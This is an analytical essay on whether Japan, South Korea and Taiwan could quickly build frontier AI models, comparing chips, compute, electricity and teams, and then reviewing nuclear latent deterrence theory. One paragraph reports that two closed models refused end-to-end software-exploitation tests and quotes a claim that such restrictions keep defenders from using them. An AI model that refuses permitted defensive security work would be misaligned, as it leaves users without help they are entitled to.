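Developers that follow also need much less computation than those that go first. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, about six months after Grok 4. By Epoch's estimates, training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/86 as many as Grok 4, and it scored 148.2 on the index, level with Grok 4 within the margin of error. On the assumptions above, even 3,800 accelerators could do that much computation in about three weeks.

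Open-weight models make a crash program to train a frontier model from scratch much less attractive. After 18 months of work, a country might have a model no better than the frontier of 18 months earlier. If companies kept releasing open-weight models that stayed four months behind the frontier, anyone could download a better one. Training from scratch makes sense mainly if the releases stop, or if the country cannot trust the available models.

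Trust is a problem because the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. Taiwan and Japan would have obvious reasons to hesitate before running their governments on one during a crisis with China. A company might also stop publishing its models, although it could not take back the copies people already had. Pierre Stock of Mistral argues in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that a model is much harder to cut off once copies are all over the internet.

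Developers can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. They send the stronger model a very large number of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This spares them much of the expensive experimentation that went into the original. Ward-Jackson and McBride put distillation at the center of their plan, but they would apply it to open-weight models. This is safer because a country that relied on distilling closed American models would have to stop if it lost access to them.

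### What Mistral Large 4 shows

Mistral's experience is the best evidence of what a developer outside the United States and China can do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, the company trained Mistral Large 4 from scratch in roughly two months on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators in its own European data centers. If those chips ran at the speed assumed above, the run took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as Kimi K2.5's training but about a thirtieth as many as Grok 4's.

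The preview version scored 38 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, which called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro the highest at 46. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then among the best closed models, scored 53, according to Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*. By mid-November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Epoch AI's index, according to its *Our latest work*.

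Mistral's models are generally much weaker than the frontier, but its Large 4 scored 82 percent on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0 and 1 percent because they refused the tasks. Large 4 did worse than both on two other security tests. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net that some customers had little or no access to closed models and so could not use them to defend themselves. These restrictions are a mild version of the cutoff that AI latency is meant to insure against, and companies imposed them without any international crisis.

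Large 4 also weakens one of the arguments for AI latency. Ward-Jackson and McBride call it untenable for Europe to build fully sovereign models from scratch, yet five months later Mistral had built a respectable model on a small cluster. According to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company raised 3 billion euros in September in a round led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics. That is roughly 1% of the $300 billion estimate, although the estimate covers a set of digital technologies and Mistral still depends on American chips. A country can apparently afford to build a model well below the frontier if it can buy accelerators.

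Matching the frontier would be much harder, even for Mistral. It plans to have 18,000 of the same accelerators, which would need about a year for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Mistral also had experience that a latent country might lack. Before it attempted Large 4, it had trained Mistral Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 older Nvidia chips, as it reported at that model's release. A government with plenty of chips and money but no team with that experience could not expect to finish a comparable model in two months.

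## What Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have and lack for frontier AI

South Korea is the closest of the three to building a frontier model. Several of its companies have trained large models from scratch, its government is buying tens of thousands of accelerators, and a state-backed frontier project will start in March 2027. Japan has promised more public money to a single developer, but its developers have achieved less so far. Taiwan makes most of the chips that frontier models run on, but it keeps few of them and has little spare electricity to run more. Even Taiwan and South Korea, which make the most important parts, have to buy finished accelerators from American companies.

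### South Korea

An accelerator can work only as fast as its memory supplies it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and the American firm Micron make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. Samsung also makes advanced processors, though far fewer than Taiwan's TSMC. South Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design AI chips, but these mainly run trained models. They could free Nvidia's accelerators for training but would not replace them.

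In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea with up to 260,000 accelerators. The government, Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and the internet company Naver will each build computing centers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, the science minister said the plan still stood, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). If one Blackwell chip counts as two and a half of the older H100s, all 260,000 would have less than half the computing power of Colossus 2.

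The government wants 50,000 of these accelerators for itself. By mid-November 2026 it had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, and expected another 14,000 by early 2027, according to SBS's *젠슨 황 없는 엔비디아…한국 GPU 26만 장 공급 약속 유지*. A national computing center is acquiring 15,000 more. A single cluster of 50,000 such chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 130 days, but South Korea's are not in a single cluster. Three companies (Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group) will run the 10,000 that the government is buying in 2026 for 2 trillion won, according to 최 (2026), *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. The government intends them for Korean AI in general, so a crash program would have to take them from other users.

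South Korea has enough electricity overall. A one-gigawatt data center running all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 percent of the roughly 600 the country generates annually. Delivering the power is harder, because many power stations are on the coast while data centers cluster around Seoul, and new transmission lines take years to build.

Money is less of a problem for South Korea than it was. President Lee Jae Myung proposed spending 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) on AI and semiconductors in 2027, nearly double the 2026 figure, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). A public-private fund of 150 trillion won had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related firms by November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors*. Private investors have shifted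 from AI service firms to AI chip and model developers, whose share of AI start-up funding rose from 25.6 percent in 2025 to 60.2 percent in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI startup funding boom benefits select few* (2026). The industry is still small beside the American one. Six of the world's 403 AI unicorns, start-ups valued at a billion dollars or more, are South Korean and 284 are American, according to 세계일보's *정부, 2030년까지 기업가치 1조 AI 스타트업 20곳 육성* (2026).

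### South Korea's model contest

The best evidence of South Korea's ability to build models comes from a government contest that began in 2025. Five teams competed to build a national foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt), which they had to train from scratch. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver had been a favorite, but it had adapted existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The from-scratch rule makes sense for a country worried about losing access to foreign models, because adapting someone else's model doesn't show that a team could build its own.

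A start-up called Motif Technologies then joined LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. In August the ministry eliminated Motif as well, although its model scored highest of the four on Artificial Analysis's index, with 47 against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, and expert reviews and user ratings for the rest. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability and applicability (The Korea Times, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif objected, but in October its three rivals were still in the contest without it.

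Motif's model still ranked tenth in the world, and the ministry called it the best from outside the United States and China. In October, Artificial Analysis said the same of Mistral Large 4, which scored only 38. The August and October scores are therefore probably not on the same scale, and the nine-point gap between Motif and Mistral is not a reliable comparison.

The teams did this with modest computing power. The government lent each about 768 B200s in the first half of 2026. On the training-speed assumptions used earlier, those chips could do about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran nonstop for six months. That is nearly twice the estimate for Kimi K2.5 but about 1/47 of the estimate for Grok 4. The companies may also have used their own chips. Since Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4, the shortage of computing power cannot fully explain why the Korean models trail the best Chinese ones.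 Chinese developers have also got more out of each chip.

South Korea now has at least four teams that have trained a large model from scratch, the practical experience that would take a newcomer longest to acquire. SK Telecom's first entry had 519 billion parameters, the most of any Korean model at the time, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). Upstage planned to recruit AI scholars from Stanford and New York University. But the contest also spread scarce chips among competitors, and Ryu has acknowledged that it left a stigma on the losers.

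### South Korea's frontier project

South Korea's government originally wanted its sovereign model contest to produce a model with about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. It has since accepted that the best models are improving too fast for that, mainly because of the April 2026 preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but the science ministry has added a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

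Under the plan reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the government would invest as a shareholder, and companies would have to match its contribution. About 800 billion won would go to training data and 3.9 trillion won to 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin accelerators. That is 390 million won per chip, almost twice the average in the 2026 purchase, so the sum presumably includes servers, networking and other equipment.

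If each Rubin chip did the work of three or four B200s, the 10,000 would equal 30,000 to 40,000 B200s and could repeat Grok 4's run in five to seven months. In roughly two days, they could do as much computation as Kimi K2.5's training took. But a frontier run in 2027 will probably be much larger than Grok 4's, and Ryu does not claim that South Korea can keep up. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026) reports that he told reporters in early October that competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic, and set the goal of approaching the best Chinese models. He thought a model at that level could solve a great many problems. His goal resembles the "good enough" model that Ward-Jackson and McBride want for Europe, except that South Korea intends to build it now instead of waiting for a crisis.

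Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University asked the government to define the frontier project's goal and timeline, pointing out that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expected companies and public bodies to abandon the contest's models if the frontier project succeeded, and wondered whether South Korea needed both. They have a point. The whole frontier project has 10,000 chips, so setting aside another 1,000 for each contest finalist would be a large commitment.

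### Japan

Japan supplies much of what chip factories need, including silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings and machinery, but no factory in the country yet makes processors as advanced as Nvidia's. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with government support, is building a plant in Hokkaido to make them, using technology from IBM. It made its first trial transistors in July 2025 and plans mass production in 2027. The government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen by 2025. Even if the plant opens on time, it will need customers with chip designs, and it will take years of practice to make large numbers of processors with few defects.

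Japan's public supercomputers are too small for a frontier training run. Fugaku, the world's fastest from 2020 to 2022, uses Fujitsu's general-purpose processors and has no accelerators. ABCI 3.0, the AI supercomputer of the national research institute AIST, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the machine has perhaps two-thirds of the computing power Mistral used to train Large 4. It would take more than seven years to repeat Grok 4's training run. The telecoms and investment group SoftBank had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips by mid-2025.

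The Japanese government's main effort to build a model is Noetra, a company launched in July 2026 by 44 firms, including SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The government will give the project up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years, starting with 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that later payments depend on progress. Public money will also pay for about 27,500 Rubin chips, which Noetra expects to have running at Sakai, near Osaka, by 2028, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

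At the Sakai site, SoftBank is converting a former Sharp liquid-crystal display factory into a data center of about 150 megawatts. Electricity is not a serious national obstacle, since a one-gigawatt data center would use less than 1 percent of the roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours Japan generates in a year.

On the same rough equivalence as before, 27,500 Rubin chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in two to three months. But if frontier runs grow fivefold a year, they will be more than 50 times larger by the beginning of 2028 than they were in mid-2025. Noetra aims to build a model of about a trillion parameters by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*. Leading models had already reached that size when the plan became public, as 아시아투데이's *日 ‘AI 국가연합’ 출범…소프트뱅크·NEC·혼다·소니, 1조 파라미터 美中추격* notes. Parameter count is only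 a crude guide to ability, but a developer that expects to need several years to reach today's size is not planning to compete at the frontier.

Noetra's founders want their model to control robots, vehicles and factory machinery, and Japan's manufacturers have decades of data on such work that American companies lack. The government hopes for 10 million AI-equipped robots by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). A model for controlling machines may well be a better investment than a second-rate chatbot, but it would not replace the general-purpose models that Japan's large companies now rent from OpenAI and Anthropic or adapt from Alibaba.

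Japan is also short of people who have trained strong models. 아시아투데이, citing the *Yomiuri* newspaper, reports that about 100 AI developers would work on the project. Some have relevant experience, because SoftBank had trained a model of about 460 billion parameters and chose the executive in charge of its models to lead Noetra. Noetra plans to publish its first model by March 2027, and that model will be a much better measure of the team's ability than its budget.

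### Taiwan

Taiwan hosts more AI hardware production than any other country. By a commonly cited estimate, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors. It manufactures accelerators for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and does most of the packaging that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble a large share of the world's AI servers.

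Few of those servers stay in Taiwan. The national supercomputing center announced a machine with more than 1,700 Nvidia H200s in 2025. In May of that year, Foxconn and Nvidia announced a government-backed machine with 10,000 Blackwell chips. That machine would take nearly two years to repeat Grok 4's training run, though the factories that make its chips produce 10,000 of them in a few days.

Electricity is one reason for the difference. Foxconn said it would build its site in stages, up to 100 megawatts, because power was scarce. A one-gigawatt data center would use about 3 percent of the roughly 290 terawatt-hours that Taiwan generates in a year, twice the share it would take in South Korea. TSMC already uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity, and its newer factories need more. The state power company stopped approving large new data centers in the north in 2024, and Taiwan closed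 its last nuclear reactor in May 2025.

The power shortage would be worst in the kind of crisis that might make a country want AI latency. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy, generates over 40 percent of its electricity from natural gas and stores only enough gas for about two weeks. If China blockaded the island, a training run lasting months would have to compete for power with hospitals, water pumps and the armed forces.

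Taiwan has plenty of money. TSMC spent about $40 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, more than ten times what South Korea has set aside for its frontier project. Taiwan's engineers are among the best in the world at making chips, but few of them have trained a large model. The government's TAIDE project adapts Meta's Llama models to Taiwan's language and culture. Foxconn also built its FoxBrain model on Llama, using 120 H100s in about four weeks. That training run took on the order of 10²³ operations, roughly 1/5,000 of Grok 4's. Neither TAIDE nor FoxBrain would have passed the originality test that eliminated Naver from South Korea's contest.

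### Making chips and commanding them

Unlike a state with an enrichment plant, which can decide for itself to turn reactor fuel into bomb material, Taiwan cannot decide alone to turn TSMC's factories over to its own accelerators. The factories need chip designs, and the best ones for training belong to Nvidia and a few other American companies. Engineers draw those designs with software from a handful of suppliers, the largest being the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. The factories print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which need its spare parts and technicians.

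The manufacturers do not own what they produce either. TSMC manufactures to order, and customers reserve its capacity long in advance. SK Hynix likewise sells its memory under contract to companies that build accelerators. South Korea therefore has to wait for Nvidia's products like other buyers, even though the memory inside them often comes from South Korean factories. Huang's resignation prompted the science ministry to call a meeting with Nvidia to check that deliveries were not at risk.

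Taiwan could in principle seize the accelerators on its territory. Nvidia sells millions a year, so 50,000 is only a week or two of production. A government that did this would get one batch of chips but sacrifice its most important industry, because customers would move their orders and foreign suppliers might stop servicing the factories. Many of the seized parts would not yet be working servers, and Taiwan would still need the power to run them.

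Designing a home-grown accelerator would avoid the legal problem but take much longer. South Korea's Rebellions has made a lot of progress towards one, and Samsung manufactures its newest chip. Yet in November 2026 Rebellions agreed to use Nvidia's technology to connect its chips to Nvidia's. Its chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, said that copying Nvidia's connections and server racks alone would take three to four years and a huge amount of capital, according to 이 (2026), *AI 고점론 속 "가장 싼 토큰"…韓 업계, 엔비디아와 데이터센터 판 키운다*. A training run needs these connections because tens of thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Developers would also have to rewrite software they have spent years building around Nvidia's chips.

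### The slowest input in each country

The table compares the three countries at the end of 2026. The figures for Taiwan and for Japan's existing machines date from 2025.

| Input | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made at home | Most high-bandwidth memory; some advanced processors | Materials and machinery; Rapidus plans production in 2027 | About 90% of the most advanced processors |
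| Accelerators in place | About 21,000 secured by the government | 6,128 in the main public AI machine; over 10,000 at SoftBank | Over 1,700 in the national machine |
| Accelerators planned | Up to 260,000, plus 10,000 for the frontier project | 27,500 for Noetra by 2028 | 10,000 with Foxconn |
| Share of national electricity that a 1-gigawatt site would use | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3% |
| Public money for a national model | $3.5 billion, to be matched by companies | Up to $6.2 billion over five years | Small program to adapt foreign models |
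| Experience of large training runs | At least four teams | SoftBank's team; about 100 developers planned for Noetra | Very little |
| Models | Motif 3, tenth in the world in August 2026 | SoftBank's 460 billion parameters; Noetra's first due by March 2027 | Adaptations of Llama |

A large data center with enough electricity would take South Korea the longest to obtain. It has teams that can train models, and it has ordered far more accelerators than it has gathered in any one place. SK Telecom's technology chief, Chung Suk-geun, said at the same November event that the industry's main concern had moved from models to accelerators, then to memory and now to data centers. His company wants to build data centers, so he has an interest in that view, but Epoch AI's figure of about two years for a gigawatt-scale site supports it. South Korea could attempt a run the size of Grok 4's sooner if the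 government were willing to gather its scattered chips.

Of the things Japan lacks for frontier AI, an experienced team would probably take the longest to get. Noetra expects its chips by 2028 but its trillion-parameter model only by the end of the decade, which suggests that hardware is not the only constraint. Part of the delay may come from the robot data that the model needs. In an emergency, Japan could rent accelerators in foreign data centers or take over SoftBank's, but engineers learn to train large models mainly by training them. Hiring people who have already done it would be the quickest remedy, though Japan would be competing for them with much richer American companies.

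Of the inputs Taiwan would need for frontier AI, electricity is the slowest to expand. Taiwan could hire engineers and, while trade continued, buy accelerators from the companies whose chips it makes, but new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. In peacetime it could get around this by renting computing power abroad, but a blockade might cut off both the fuel for its own power stations and the undersea cables that connect it to data centers elsewhere.

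## How the ability to build a bomb can deter

A country that is able to build a bomb can sometimes deter its rivals without building one. The effect seems to be modest, and it can reverse if rivals think the country is racing for a weapon. Whether AI latency could protect Japan, South Korea or Taiwan depends partly on why nuclear latency deters when it does.

Fuhrmann (2024) gives the fullest explanation in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the theoretical chapter of *Influence Without Arms*. The chapter opens with a warning that General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, gave in March 1977. He said that if anyone attacked Yugoslavia, it would arm itself with nuclear weapons and a world war would follow. He added that the decision hardly depended on Yugoslavia, so other governments could prevent a Yugoslav bomb by keeping the peace. The threat and the promise attached to it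 were clear, but Yugoslavia could not have carried out the threat quickly, because its reprocessing plant near Belgrade could produce only laboratory amounts of plutonium.

### Three routes to deterrence

The mildest version of the threat is to build a bomb without using it, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. It can work because most governments would dislike having another nuclear power in the world. A rival's bomb would limit what their armed forces could do. The United States could invade Iraq in 2003 and attack Libya in 2011 partly because neither country had one. A new arsenal also brings a risk of accidents, and a leader's opponents at home may blame him for the arsenal, as Barack Obama blamed George W. Bush for North Korea's in the 2008 presidential campaign.

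In a December 2024 talk, Fuhrmann quoted an unnamed official in Japan's defence ministry making this kind of threat. The official said Japan would probably begin the process of building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit it, even one without a nuclear warhead. Leaders have also used the threat to discourage a rival from building a bomb. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said in 1961 that his country would get nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel built them.

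Deterrence by delayed attack goes further, because the state threatens to build a bomb during the war and then use it. The threat is plausible because governments usually see nuclear weapons as a last resort and may not consider using them until long after the fighting starts. Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert over Vietnam in October 1969, about four years after the first American combat troops arrived. Fuhrmann suggests that China and North Korea might therefore be wise to treat Japan as if it already had nuclear weapons.

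Iran's former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that once Iran had mastered the production of nuclear fuel, its neighbours would draw the proper conclusion and see that attacking it would be foolhardy. He did not say whether Iran would only build a bomb or also use it. Leaders have good reason to be vague about this because an open threat of nuclear attack would bring condemnation.

In deterrence by doubt, rivals suspect that the state may already have a bomb. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops. Iraq had begun a crash program in August 1990, hoping to have a weapon by the following April. But the American-led coalition went ahead with its ground attack in February and freed Kuwait in four days, so the case is weak evidence that deterrence by doubt works. Fuhrmann leaves out Israel after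 1967, when it was widely believed to have built its first bomb, because counting it as merely latent would make latency look more effective than it is.

A state has to act differently depending on which of the three routes it uses. Visible restraint helps most when the threat is simply to arm, but it removes the doubt that the third route depends on.

| Route | Punishment | When it would come | Effect of visible restraint |
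|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to arm | The rival has to live with a new nuclear power | Once the state has built a bomb | Essential |
| Delayed attack | A nuclear strike | Once the state has built a bomb | Helpful, because it calms rivals |
| Doubt | A nuclear strike | Possibly at once | Harmful, because rivals stop wondering |

### Why latent threats often fail

A latent state can punish an attacker with a nuclear weapon only after it has built one. Some leaders may not look that far ahead, and others may expect to win the war, destroy the nuclear plants or force the state to give up before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and Fuhrmann doubts that any non-nuclear state today could assemble a bomb fast enough to stop such a conquest.

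People also care less about harm far in the future. Criminologists have found that punishment deters crime less when it comes long after the offence. Similarly, a leader who provokes another country into building a bomb may have left office before the bomb exists.

Fuhrmann makes this argument in words, but it also fits in a single inequality. The prospect of a bomb deters an attack if:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *d*ᵗ × *C* > *B*

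Here *P*₁ is the chance that the latent state gets a bomb if its rival attacks, and *P*₀ is the chance if the rival leaves it alone. *C* is the harm the bomb would do to the rival, and *B* is what the rival expects to gain by attacking. *t* is the delay in years, and *d* is how heavily the rival weighs harm one year away compared with the same harm today.

Suppose the rival would gain 20 units of whatever it values from the attack, would lose 40 to the other state's bomb, and discounts future losses by 10 percent a year (so *d* is 0.9). These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates which beliefs make the threat work.

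| What the rival believes | *P*₁ | *P*₀ | Delay | Expected cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state is restrained and close to a bomb | 80% | 5% | 1 year | 27 |
| The state is restrained but far from a bomb | 80% | 5% | 5 years | 18 |
| The state is already racing for a bomb | 80% | 60% | 1 year | 7 |
| The state is racing, and an attack would set it back | 30% | 60% | 1 year | −11 |

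Only the restrained state close to a bomb deters the attack. If the rival thinks an attack would make the bomb less likely, as in the last row, the program becomes an extra reason to attack. Delay matters much less when the threatened punishment is a nuclear strike. If a strike would do 1,000 units of damage to the rival, even a 5 percent chance of one five years later would amount to an expected loss of about 30 after discounting for the delay.

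Carrying out the threat would also hurt the latent state. Fuhrmann cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996. A latent state would need only a tiny fraction of that arsenal, so sanctions and the loss of a patron would probably hurt it more than the expense. The decision would also be hard to undo, since South Africa is the only country that has dismantled bombs it built itself. Rivals may therefore reasonably doubt that a government would carry out the threat over a minor dispute.

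Getting close to a bomb can also alarm rivals into acting first. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants. A frightened rival might instead start its own weapons program, or use force to settle an unrelated dispute while it still has the advantage.

### When latent deterrence can succeed

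Fuhrmann argues that a state can reduce these problems if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, has a lot at stake and shows restraint. Meeting all three makes success possible but does not guarantee it.

A country with a working enrichment plant can build a bomb sooner, because building a plant from scratch is slow and often fails. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, and only seven succeeded. Those seven took ten years on average to build their first demonstration plant.

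The plant also draws rivals' attention to a possible bomb that they might otherwise overlook. In the early 1980s, Argentina and Belgium would probably have needed about the same time to build a bomb. Other governments worried about Argentina, which was working on enrichment, but there is no sign that they worried about Belgium, whose reprocessing plant had closed in 1974. The cost of the plant makes the warning more believable, because a government that pays for one and puts up with foreign objections is probably more serious about keeping the option of a bomb than one that only talks.

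Fuhrmann also expected working plants to make a preventive attack less attractive, because an advanced program usually has several sites, some underground, and bombing them could spread radioactive material. The June 2025 attacks on Iran's enrichment plants count against this part of the theory, because the plants were already operating.

High stakes make a threat to build a bomb credible. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody had reason to fear that Japan would build a bomb in response. An invasion would give them reason to, since governments have often started weapons programs after serious military threats. China made a strong push for the bomb after its crisis with the United States over the Taiwan Strait in 1954 and 1955, and Iran's weapons work began during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. During the Falklands War in 1982, staff at the US National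 Security Council warned that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine nuclear capability almost certain.

To show restraint, a state can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept inspections, and avoid work that has no civilian use, such as designing the explosive parts of a weapon or preparing a test site. In the inequality above, these steps keep *P*₀ low. They can do little to reassure a rival whose main fear is a third country. South Korea could have promised never to build a bomb and still not have reassured North Korea, which was more worried about American weapons.

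A country can also be so reassuring that its rivals hardly think about its capability. Ford says that Germany's share in Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, rightly worries few people because Germany doesn't cause instability and isn't really close to a weapon. Such restraint reassures rivals but may leave a country with too little to threaten them with.

### Weaponless deterrence and its critics

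The idea that countries could deter one another without finished bombs began as a disarmament proposal. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 US government study, recommended spreading nuclear plants among many countries. Ford explains that if one government seized the plants on its territory, it would not gain an advantage, because the others would have similar plants on theirs.

The disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell revived the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them quickly. No ready weapons could then be launched by accident, and any government considering war would know that its victim could rearm. Schell compared the change to chess players calling off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. In 1997 Michael Mazarr, who called such a system "virtual nuclear arsenals", saw enormous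 potential in it but admitted that thinking about it was still too rudimentary for a final verdict. In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) points out that the idea draws on the realist argument that states must rely on themselves, an argument usually used for other purposes.

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought it would be dangerous for states to give up their nuclear weapons and rely on the ability to rebuild them. In *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, Waltz (1997) expected states in a crisis to hurry to rearm, because the first to finish might exploit its brief monopoly. According to The National Interest's *A TNI Classic*, he still argued in 2010 that countries should shrink their nuclear arsenals but not abolish them, because the weapons had kept the peace for 65 years. Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, had called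 a similar race to rearm a "mobilization war". The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor".

Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, had a different objection. He accepted that, in theory, the prospect of rearmament might discourage war, but thought it unwise to count on every government to look that far ahead. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, which Ford wrote for a conference in 2010, discusses the criticisms by Kahn, Waltz and others. Ford thought actual weapons must count for more than potential ones.

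Most of these objections concern a world in which everyone has disarmed. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, so Japan could not gain a monopoly by building one, and Waltz's argument about a race to be first is much weaker. A finished arsenal probably deters better than a latent one, but a government deciding whether to keep an enrichment plant needs to know whether latency is better than having no nuclear option at all.

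Quinlan's objection still applies, however, because a rival has to think about the bomb to be deterred by it. Latency may also matter more now than it did in the Cold War. Ford notes that when the superpowers had more than 60,000 weapons between them, even a small existing arsenal was arguably negligible.

### What the statistics show

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether latent states face fewer conflicts. Fuhrmann and Tkach looked at pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, counting every pair twice so that each country appeared once as the possible attacker. They asked whether the possible attacker had started a militarised dispute, meaning it had threatened, displayed or used force. They added latency to an existing model that accounted for other causes of conflict.

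With those other factors at their average values, a latent country was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute. The link remained when the model controlled for whether the target was pursuing a bomb. Latent countries also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the model controlled for weapons programs. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their evidence preliminary and warned that a correlation does not prove latency caused the difference.

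Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design, counted only violent disputes, and found no significant relationship between latency and being attacked. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), they conclude that latency "provides few security benefits" and "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected it to do Iran's economy and security more harm than good, even after the 2015 agreement that limited the Iranian program.

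The two studies may be more compatible than they appear. Latency might discourage threats and shows of force without preventing fighting. But that would fit poorly with Fuhrmann's theory, which predicts that latent deterrence works best when the stakes are high. Violent disputes are also less common, so a real but small effect on them would be harder to detect. Fuhrmann later criticized both studies, including his own, for not identifying the conditions under which latency deters.

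The newer tests separate restrained programs from those racing for a bomb. *Reaping Rewards*, the statistical chapter of Fuhrmann's book (2024), examines fatal disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments. In his talk, Fuhrmann explained that he tested preferences by taking pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 and comparing their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. He then looked at how that similarity changed after one of the two gained an enrichment or reprocessing capability.

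To estimate the effect, he combined matching and weighting with difference-in-differences. Matching compares pairs in which a country became latent with similar pairs in which neither did. Weighting gives more influence to the comparison pairs most like those in the first group. Difference-in-differences then compares how much the two groups changed, so that a general easing of world tensions does not count as an effect of latency.

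For example, suppose two rivals had a similarity score of 0.50 before one became latent and 0.56 afterwards, while comparable pairs went from 0.50 to 0.52. The rivals' score rose by 0.06, but 0.02 of that would probably have happened anyway. The estimated effect is 0.04, or 8 percent of the original score.

After a restrained state became latent, its preferences were 8 to 12 percent more similar to its rival's for at least six years. After a state racing for a bomb became latent, its preferences were 10 to 32 percent less similar to its rival's. Fuhrmann also reports that restrained latent states experienced fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. States racing for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

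This supports the claim that restraint matters, but several other explanations could account for part of the result:

- Governments choose whether to show restraint. One that is already getting on better with its rival may find restraint easy, and one that expects a war may race for a bomb. Better relations could therefore lead to restraint instead of the other way round. Matching cannot remove a thaw or a quarrel that researchers did not measure.
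- There are few cases. Only 33 countries have ever been latent, and fewer still were racing for a bomb. One or two unusual countries could change the estimate a good deal, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.
- Votes at the United Nations are only an indirect sign of influence. A similarity score does not reveal which rival moved, so a restrained state might have moved towards its opponent.
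- Fuhrmann classified programs by what the latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rival believed. Israeli officials, for instance, disagree with one another about Iran's intentions.

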